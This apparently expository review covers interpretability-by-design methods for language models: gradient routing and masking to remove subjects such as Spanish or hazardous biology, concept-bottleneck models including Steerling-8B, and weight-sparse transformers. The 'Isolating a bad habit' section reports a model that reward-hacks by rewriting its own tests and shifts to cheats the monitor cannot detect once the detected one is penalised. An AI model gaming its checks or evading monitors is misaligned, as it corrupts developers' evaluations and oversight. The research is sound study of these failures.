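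Absorption depends on the block being active when the network processes unlabelled data. Cloud and colleagues also tested Gururangan and colleagues' design on the children's stories, with one expert for the labelled forest stories and one for everything else. When any labels were missing, deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories while the forest expert was inactive, and had trained on far more text.

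### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to do less damage to the rest of the model. The original mask also stops gradients from passing through a block to earlier layers, which distorts what those layers learn. Selective gradient masking computes all gradients normally and then sets them to zero for the protected weights. It treats three kinds of data differently:

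| Data | Removable weights during the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Removable weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | All |
| Labelled as wanted | Off | All the others |

Switching the removable weights off for some of the wanted data prepares the model to work without them.

In the first experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, while hiding some of the Spanish labels. With 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had reached the weights that remained. This share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights. Filtering out the labelled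 Spanish instead would give a share of 100% by definition. The model's English suffered somewhat. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

A second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, using the topic labels of Wikipedia's own classifier. To make the losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues worked out how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same level:

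| Knowledge | Masking | Filtering out biology | Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% less | 95% less | 96% less |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% less | 7% less | 67% less |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% less | 10% more | 15% more |

(The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the saved computing on other articles.)

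They then retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology to see how quickly it relearned the subject. The masked model needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model on biology, and the two filtered models needed 325 and 350. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's representations of unwanted text, needed only 50. A generally weaker model might relearn more slowly, so they also compared the masked model with filtered models that had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge. The masked model still took about as long as the one trained without biology articles. But its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge had probably been easy to recover.

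The masked model was already bad at biology before the deletion: ordinary training would reach the same level with 85% less computing. Confining a subject to a small block can stop the model from learning it properly, which is a problem only for developers who also want a full version for trusted users. With looser masking and a larger block, ordinary training would match the model's biology performance with 30% less computing before deletion and 88% less after it.

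### When the block takes what people wanted

The block absorbs abilities beyond the labelled ones, and designers can't choose where absorption stops. This helps if their labels are too narrow, as with the 20 virology words, but the block may also absorb useful abilities close to the labelled ones.

No mask can separate two tasks that depend on exactly the same skill. Suppose medical questions need the same skill as virology in the two-weight example, so that their right answer is also *a* + *b* = 1. If *b* is already 1, medical texts produce no error, *a* stays at 0, and deleting the block removes the medical ability too. Training on medical texts with the block switched off would raise *a* to 1, but deleting the block would then no longer remove the virology ability.

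Real subjects overlap only partly, and the Wikipedia results suggest how much this can harm performance on related subjects. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, masking hurt performance on medicine, chemistry and environment far more than filtering out only the biology articles did. Some decline is unavoidable, because biology articles help a model learn medicine, but much of the difference probably comes from neighbouring knowledge that ended up in the block. That knowledge might also have contained biology that the developers wanted to remove, and the loss figures don't separate that biology from the rest.

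Shilov and colleagues also tested mistakes in the other direction, by randomly labelling English stories as Spanish. Masking still removed more Spanish than filtering unless every Spanish story was labelled as Spanish, though usually with some loss of English ability. But a badly defined category causes systematic errors rather than random ones. If a classifier labels every article on vaccines as a weapons article, the block consistently learns about vaccines, much as concept detectors learned the wrong concept from a vision-language model's systematic mistakes.

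### Larger language models

Two follow-ups in 2026 applied the idea to models with billions of weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion weights with a shared core and a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch on any combination of modules, and so can give different users different versions of the model from one training run.

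They scored each model's knowledge of a subject by the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss, so a removed subject should score close to 0. When half of the training data had no labels, removed subjects scored 0.60 with the modules and 0.85 with filtering. With complete labels, the modules only matched filtering, as did a simpler method that trains a small add-on for each subject after the core is finished. However, the add-ons interfered with one another when several were on at once. The case for gradient routing is therefore strongest when labels are incomplete, though even 0.60 is far from removal. Removal improved as models grew, both with the modules and with filtering.

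Roland and colleagues have not tested how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. Anthropic, where two of them work, says it has not applied the method to any of its Claude models.

These methods shape a model as it first learns. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move knowledge that finished mixture-of-experts models already had. They added eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that the model used more for hazardous text than for general text. Hazardous text then updated only the new experts, and general text updated only the old ones. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used a light version of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained.

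Removing the new experts from the model Qwen3.5 and then cleaning it up lowered its score from 83.2% to 32.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Putting the experts back into the cleaned model raised the score to 80.8%. In at least one model, the cleanup caused most of the drop. Removing the experts from Intern-S2 lowered its score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%.

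After further training on 250 million tokens, Qwen3.5 scored 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a version treated only with RMU. Intern-S2 rose back to 55.0%. Jin and colleagues kept the new experts attached during this training so that the experts could take up relevant updates, then removed them again. This is good evidence that a developer can keep training such a model without restoring most of the knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people download the public version and retrain it, because that version no longer has the experts.

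Here too, the models lost knowledge they were meant to keep. On a general knowledge test, ten subjects in biology and health made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the lost accuracy. In one model, RMU did about the same damage to these subjects, so the loss may come more from overlap between the subjects than from the routing.

### Isolating a bad habit

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the gridworld idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They gave a model with 8 billion weights arithmetic puzzles and let it return its own copy of the test that checked its answers. The model could cheat in three ways, but an automatic monitor could detect only one of them, which was to replace the test with a version that always passes.

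Penalising the detected cheat eliminated it, but the model then cheated about 26% of the time by removing a rule from the test instead. Ward and colleagues left the reward unchanged and used the monitor to choose which weights to update. Detected cheating updated only a removable add-on, and everything else updated both that add-on and a permanent one. The model cheated in up to 38% of its attempts before they deleted the removable add-on. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and its success rate on the puzzles was 16 percentage points higher than before training. A model trained without this routing still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion.

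This may not be absorption. The undetected cheats never became common during training, probably because the model was already earning its reward from the detected cheat. In other tests, the model used undetected cheats throughout training and deletion still removed most of them, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. Shilov and colleagues had found that unlabelled Spanish produced much larger relative updates in the removable weights than in the others. Ward and colleagues looked for this pattern in small experiments but did not find a strong one. Several experiments show that routing tolerates missing labels, but the reason is less certain and may differ between tasks.

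Their method can fail if what the removable part learns from detected cheats doesn't carry over to undetected ones. It can also remove useful skills, since successful honest attempts update both parts. The method also needs a monitor to label cheats. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a 2026 forum post, tried to replace these labels with directions in the model's activations, and reports that this works, but not in realistic settings.

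### Knowing where an ability is

In *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler propose using these methods to impose structure only where it matters for safety and letting training determine the rest. One example is a physics assistant without knowledge of human society or its own situation. Information about people is spread through almost all text, so nobody could filter it out, but routing a few central concepts to chosen weights might draw much of the related information there too.

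They acknowledge that the useful kinds of structure may reduce performance too much, or may not make models safer. The original method was sensitive to its settings, and it routed single words without regard to context. Routing this way will not work for a concept such as honesty, because whether a sentence is honest depends partly on what the speaker believes. They think failure would still be informative, because if researchers can't separate two abilities when they try to, others are unlikely to find them neatly separated in an ordinary network.

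"Targeted transparency", another benefit promised in the agenda, is limited. If training confines an ability to one region, people who want to understand that ability have less of the network to search, but they still have to work out what the region does. The digit experiment showed that half of the code contained almost nothing about 0–4, but not what any of its 16 numbers meant. The California number comes closest to a part people can interpret, but its name is too narrow because it also represents other states.

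Roland and colleagues say that their method places no constraints on the representations inside each module. The label "virology" identifies the texts that trained a module, and deleting that module shows what the model can't do without it. In their model with 800 million weights, each module has 49 million and works only in combination with the core, so anyone who wants to know how the model answers a virology question has to interpret both.

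## Language models that predict through named concepts

Each unit in a concept bottleneck is supposed to stand for a concept that affects the answer, which is a stronger claim than naming a module after its training texts. About a hundred concepts are sometimes enough for an image model, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and nobody can list every concept that might affect the choice. Developers have therefore added an unlabelled part alongside the named concepts, and the usefulness of the names depends on how much that part contributes to the predictions.

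### Classifying texts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, began with the easier task of classifying texts. ChatGPT wrote 208 to 476 concepts for each dataset, such as "overpriced" for Yelp reviews. A small model that turns text into vectors then scored each text's similarity to each concept. The network learned to reproduce these scores, and a final layer with few non-zero weights predicted the class from them.

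Many of the scores were wrong, so Sun and colleagues corrected them using the class labels. ChatGPT had written each concept for one particular class, and the correction set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to another class. It also set negative scores to zero. Accuracy rose by between 1 and 5 points:

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopaedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
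| Concept model, uncorrected scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concept model, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

But this correction adds information about the correct class to the concept labels. A negative review that praises the portions gets a zero for "generous portion sizes", because that concept belongs to the positive class. After the correction, any score above zero reveals the class. A network that learned these targets perfectly would be an ordinary classifier with its output spread over a few hundred concept names. The usual leakage scores would not detect this, because they are calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct. So the higher accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts got better.

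After training, the network's concepts keep some of their named meaning. When Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and another language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about high prices. People rated how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most, and the average was 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for a version of earlier designs. On film reviews, however, the two tied at 3.47. The text that most strongly activated "clever and unexpected humor" was a complaint about crude slapstick, so that unit may detect talk about humour of any quality.

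### Writing text with an unlabelled layer

Sun and colleagues built a text generator by adding a layer of named concepts on top of Llama 3 8B, with an unlabelled layer beside it. The final stage uses both layers to score every possible next token. It could ignore the named concepts and rely on the unlabelled layer alone, so they added an adversary during training. The adversary is a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the unlabelled layer, and training changes that layer until the classifier does no better than chance.

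They tested the result by setting one concept's activation to 100 and the others to zero, then using another classifier to check whether the generated text matched the chosen concept.

| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopaedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Concept recognised, no adversary | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Concept recognised, with adversary | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
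| Steering worked, no adversary | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Steering worked, with adversary | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |

The two versions recognise concepts equally well, but only the version with the adversary responds reliably when someone changes a concept. On encyclopaedia entries, the version without the adversary recognised the concept 99.3% of the time but responded to changes in it only 21% of the time. A concept unit can therefore be accurate while the rest of the model makes little use of it.

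The adversary removes only what a linear classifier can find, so the unlabelled layer may still encode the concept nonlinearly. The test is also small, because its only concepts are the datasets' class labels.

### Steerling-8B and the Atlas library

Steerling-8B has far more concepts. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts that people understand and to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The link to training data comes from a search for passages with similar representations, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages influenced the output. Steerling is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right.

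Its concepts come from Atlas, a library Guide Labs built for the purpose. The language model Mistral Small attached about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages, or chunks. The team grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent clusters. Mistral Small named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then learned to apply these concepts and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

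Nearly all the concepts describe subject matter. Science accounts for 38% of them and medicine for 8%, while only about 80 concern tone and 8 relate to alignment. A list of the top concepts behind an output can therefore show what the text is about, but it is unlikely to explain why the model got a sum wrong.

The labels are also rather loose. Mistral Small rated how strongly each concept was present in its chunk, on a scale where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or higher as a success. The original tags averaged 3.62, but labels from the smaller model, the kind used to train Steerling, averaged 2.94. People's ratings on small samples were about 0.4 higher, which is somewhat reassuring, but a model that grades its own tags may repeat the mistakes it made when tagging. Such mistakes tend to follow a pattern, and patterned errors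 did much more harm than random ones in Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments.

A study with human raters tested whether the concept names make sense. For each of 100 concepts, people saw only the words that were unusually common in its chunks and wrote their own name for it. They found the words clearly recognisable as a concept in 55% of responses and incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing the source of each name. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and human-written ones 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the raters were not approving every plausible name.

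This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of texts as well as people can. If anything, the comparison favoured the human names, because people wrote them from the same words that the raters used to judge them. But the study covers a thousandth of the library and doesn't involve Steerling's activations, so a concept with an excellent name could still have a detector that responds to something else.

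### From a labelled chunk to a score for each token

An Atlas label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but Steerling has to score the concept at every token. Training connects the two by treating the token scores as separate chances that the concept is present. If *aₜ* is the score at token *t*, the score for the chunk is

1 − (1 − *a₁*)(1 − *a₂*)(1 − *a₃*)…

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The concept loss compares this figure with the chunk's label, using only the masked tokens.

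One confident token can satisfy a "yes" label, but so can 75 tokens that score 0.04 each, which together give 95%. The loss doesn't indicate which tokens express the concept, so the network can satisfy it without locating the concept. The loss also treats every concept missing from a chunk's list as absent, although Atlas lists only the concepts its annotator noticed.

### An exact sum that blocks nothing

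The concept module sits between Steerling's last layer and the stage that scores possible tokens. For each position, the last layer outputs a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model scores a candidate token *y* by multiplying *h* by that token's weights, *W*, and adding up: *score(y) = h · W*. Steerling first splits *h* into parts:

- *k* is a sum over the named concepts, *k = a₁K₁ + a₂K₂ + …*, where *aᵢ* is a concept's score at this position and *Kᵢ* is a vector the model has learned for it.
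- *u* is a sum of the same form over 101,196 unlabelled concepts.
- *e* is the remainder, *e = h − k − u*.

The module then passes on *k + u + e*. Substituting the definition of *e* gives

*k + u + (h − k − u) = h*.

The final stage therefore receives the same input as it would without the module. Each token's score is the sum *k · W + u · W + e · W*, and the contribution of every named concept can be calculated exactly.

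The attribution would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. Suppose the score for the token "goal" is 5, with 1 from the named concepts, 3 from the unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder. If the named vectors were replaced with random ones that happened to contribute −2, the remainder would rise to 4 and the total would still be 5. The total doesn't change because Steerling, unlike a strict bottleneck, uses all of *h* to compute the answer, whatever the concepts are.

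Training discourages the model from relying on *e*. Dropout deletes parts of *e* at random, at a rate of 10% in the main training run and 30% later, and the sum no longer equals *h* while this happens. But dropout on *e* doesn't discourage the model from relying on *u*, which also has no human labels. A separate loss trains *u* to reproduce whatever the correct named concepts don't account for, and another penalises correlation between *k* and *u*.

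A person who changes a concept's score must hold *e* fixed, because recomputing *e* would cancel the change exactly. With *e* fixed, the token's score moves by the predicted amount. However, *u* and *e* may also hold information about that concept, which the edit doesn't remove.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder, *e*, from a smaller model. The model's predictions were worse throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They therefore kept *e*. Even without *e*, the model was not a strict bottleneck, because the unlabelled concepts still carried whatever the named ones lacked.

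### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues divide faithfulness into two kinds. An attribution is causally faithful if its variables take part in the computation, it correctly predicts the effects of interventions, and training has prepared the model for those interventions. It is semantically faithful if each variable's description is accurate and the variables account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported.

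They treat leakage as a semantic problem. In their example, a variable named "sports" also encodes gender. The attribution is causally faithful because it still gives the correct effect of changing the variable, but the name leaves out part of what the variable encodes.

The distinction is useful because it separates arithmetic from meaning. In Steerling, the algebra already guarantees most of the causal part, and would do so even with random vectors. What users care about depends almost entirely on the semantic part. A lender who sees "sports" as the reason for a decision needs to know that the variable doesn't also encode gender, and exact arithmetic can't show that.

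The guarantee also covers only the last step, from *h* to the token. Thirty-two layers produce *h*, and the attribution doesn't explain how. Madsen and colleagues say plainly that they do not claim the whole model is understandable. (Weight-sparse transformers try to make those earlier layers readable instead.)

### How much do the named concepts carry?

Madsen and colleagues report four interpretability measures at three stages: after the main training run, after a further 150 billion tokens, and after training to follow instructions.

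| Measure | Main run | Further training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prediction from named and unlabelled concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between concept vectors and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between *k* and *u* (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The remainder's share falls from about 15% to 11%. But the first row combines named and unlabelled concepts, and Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the named ones, so a model that relied almost wholly on unlabelled concepts could score just as well. The figure for named concepts is the most important missing number, because people chose the meanings of only those concepts in advance.

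The share can also mislead because it adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the named concepts contribute +10 to a token's score, the unlabelled concepts −9 and the remainder +1. The named and unlabelled concepts together get a share of 19/20, or 95%, although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

For the second row, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most match the concept's name. An average near 3.8 means that most of the tokens are usually relevant. This is the best evidence that the vectors' meanings roughly match their names. The rating does not test whether a concept activates on relevant text, so a "sports" detector that responded to tax law could still get a 5.

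The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well. In a test on held-out text, Atlas's annotator gave each chunk about 8 of the 33,732 concepts. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept an 8 in 33,732 chance would also have a loss of about 0.002. The loss averages over all the concepts, and almost all of them are obviously absent from any given chunk. Accuracy on the concepts that are present would be much more informative, as it was for Grounding DINO.

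The overlap measure detects only linear relations between *k* and *u*, and Mahinpei and colleagues had already shown that uncorrelated representations can still contain information about each other. Instruction training undid the earlier improvement on this measure, leaving more overlap than after the main run. None of the four measures is a leakage score like those Skirzyński and colleagues computed for image models.

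### What happens with scale, and what it costs

Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models of 10 million to 5 billion weights, with and without the concept module, to test whether the module's penalty grows with model size. They conclude that it does not, and that the module shifts the scaling curve by a small, fixed amount for each type of model.

In the fitted curves, the penalty appears to shrink as compute grows. For diffusion models, loss scales as compute to the power −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. Madsen and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as an advantage. The concept list is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's weights but only 4% of Steerling's. This makes the smallest concept models unusually weak, which makes the curve look steeper.

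This is fair evidence that the penalty does not grow within the tested range. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest test, and its loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 predicted by the better of two fits. No one trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, so the module's penalty at 8 billion weights is unknown. A small penalty would not be surprising, because the final stage can still use all of *h*.

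The four interpretability measures also improved with compute in the smaller models. Larger models were mainly better at detecting concepts and keeping *k* and *u* separate, while more training data mainly improved the match between vectors and names. In Steerling's own training, however, the match peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and then declined, and the overlap between *k* and *u* rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the overlap to their training schedule, which masked more and more of the text while supplying fewer correct concept values.

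The other evidence on cost comes from other developers' models, which used between 2 and 16 times as much compute:

| Model | Before instruction training, average of 7 tests | After, average of 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

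Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling scores within about 10% of these models on average. That fits the first column, where the others average 57.8. After instruction training, Steerling scores about a quarter below the others' average of 45.4. Neither gap isolates the effect of interpretability, because Steerling also had less compute, was trained on little mathematics or code in its main run, and uses a less common type of model.

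### Steering by concept

To steer Steerling towards a concept, a user adds that concept's vector to the model's hidden state in several layers before the module. Madsen and colleagues tried this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2, once for the presence of the concept and once for quality:

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
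| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After the main run, roughly a third of the concepts never switched on, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Madsen and colleagues link this to the concepts being rarer and to the absence of such pushes in training. The architecture allows it because the weights that detect a concept are separate from the vector that expresses it, and no loss had linked the two.

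During further training, they injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the matching concept and producing words typical of it. Steering improved, and in a smaller trial this training did not noticeably harm other abilities. But because the training teaches the model to respond to interventions, the improvement shows little about what the concepts do when nobody intervenes, as with Espinosa Zarlenga's 22 neurons.

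Describing the concept in the prompt produced much better text than steering did, though the concept was somewhat less present. Guide Labs has said that concept steering can replace thousands of safety training examples. A test on random concepts, most of them presumably ordinary subjects, does not support a claim that strong.

### Wrong and missing concepts

One of the small-scale trials comes close to testing what happens when concepts lose their meaning. During training, the module sometimes receives the labelled concept values instead of the model's own predictions, which makes the model less likely to encode other information in those predictions. In one version this continued half of the time, and in another it faded out completely. Performance was the same in both, but the match between vectors and names reached about 3.7 in the first version and stalled near 2.6 in the second. The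 vectors can therefore match their names less closely without any change in benchmark results.

Madsen and colleagues also tried five unlabelled concepts for every named one instead of three, and found no benefit. They did not withhold part of the library, corrupt its labels, or compare its vectors with random ones. These experiments would take fairly little compute in a small model. If the designers removed every medical concept and trained the model again, information about medicine might move into the unlabelled concepts or the remainder. That would not mislead anyone, because neither is meant to represent a particular subject. But the information might also move into named concepts such as "chemistry", whose labels would then be misleading.

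Either way, the model would probably write almost as well about medicine as before, because *h* still reaches the final stage intact. That protects performance when the concept list is wrong, so performance can't be used to detect the error. The published measures don't test whether such leakage would be benign in Espinosa Zarlenga's sense.

### Outside evaluations

Little outside work on Steerling has appeared so far. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects to training a model on the same labelled concepts that people then use to inspect it. It argues that this could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The worry is reasonable, and McGrath conceded a version of it about tools used during training. Taken literally, it is overstated, because the named concepts do contribute to every token's score. It remains unclear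 whether they contribute much and whether their effects match their names.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested control directly by overwriting Steerling's concept activations with chosen values, and also ran experiments on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The paper describes all 33,732 of Steerling's concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues class only 8% of them under medicine, so the library fits medical questions less well than the paper implies. Overwriting may also have failed because of the module's design, since changing a named concept does not change whatever *u* and *e* carry about the same subject, and the final stage still uses that information.

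## Language models with sparse or separated internal connections

Steerling's attributions don't explain what happens inside its 32 layers. Some designers constrain a model's inner layers instead. They restrict only the form of the computation, for example by allowing each neuron just a few connections.

Restricting a model's internal connections is a weaker structural prior than a concept list. Because designers name no concepts, they can't leave one out, mislabel one or borrow one from unsuitable data. But the restriction can still be wrong, because a task may need more connections than it allows. A network can also meet the restriction and carry the same information another way. And people can still mislabel a part when they interpret it after training.

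### Softmax linear units

An early attempt ran into a workaround of this kind. Language models usually alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted each feed-forward neuron to respond to one thing. They changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, to

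SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*),

where softmax gives each neuron a share that grows exponentially with its input, and the shares add up to 1. Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons.

On its own, the change made models perform only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after the function, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size, removed this loss in performance. In blinded tests, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what 60% of the neurons responded to, compared with 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

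The normalisation also undid part of the constraint. Suppose a feature spreads over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). The new function shrinks this to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), so the neurons look only weakly active at that point. The normalisation then subtracts the average, 0.19, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.25, which restores (1, −1, 1, −1). Elhage and colleagues found evidence that their models kept some features at small magnitudes in this way. They still considered the change worthwhile, because they could understand more neurons than before. But the hidden features may have become harder to find than in an ordinary model, and someone who looked only at the readable neurons could wrongly think they understood the whole layer.

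### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between neurons in models trained at OpenAI to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

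To measure whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a minimal circuit, the smallest set of parts that can do the task without the rest:

1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
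2. They froze each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation.
3. They trained the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to do the task well with as few nodes as possible.
4. They kept the smallest set that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, and counted the nonzero weights connecting its nodes.

At any given task loss, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss on code. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit. Task performance fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary for doing the tasks well.

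### Two circuits traced through

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first feed-forward layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. The first signal is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

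The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to the average to detect a list inside a list. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model, and it did wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error on a simple list.

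These predictions are the paper's best evidence that a circuit describes the real computation, because the search for the circuit did not use such inputs. But the description is incomplete. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts it leaves out have another 1,217. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

### The cost, and bridges to dense models

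Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights leave most of that capacity unused. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A forum post on the work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a drawback that the researchers accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

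To get around this drawback, they propose training a sparse model as a partner to an existing dense one. Before each layer, a "bridge" translates activations between the two models in either direction. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises differences between their output and the dense model's.

In a test on four-layer models, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that indicated the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

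These two hand-picked edits show that a readable signal in one model can steer another. They are weaker evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit, because training rewarded the bridges for producing activations that the dense model could use.

### Whether a smaller circuit is a more faithful one

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiments on simple English stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks and less consistently smaller ones on the third. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models did.

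In one task, the model had to write "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but the search can evidently produce a circuit for behaviour that the model doesn't have.

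Searching for a circuit can also find the wrong rule for behaviour the model does have. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples used in the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that almost always failed on such pairs. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

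Layer normalisation is also partly responsible. Switching off most of a model's nodes shrinks its activations, and the final normalisation scales up whatever remains. A few nodes that originally contributed little can then determine the answer. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's researchers set them to their average values. In hindsight, Drori suspects that using averages would have produced larger but more faithful circuits, so the results may overstate the problem with OpenAI's circuits. Drori also says the results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which supposedly irrelevant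 nodes take values from other inputs instead of their averages.

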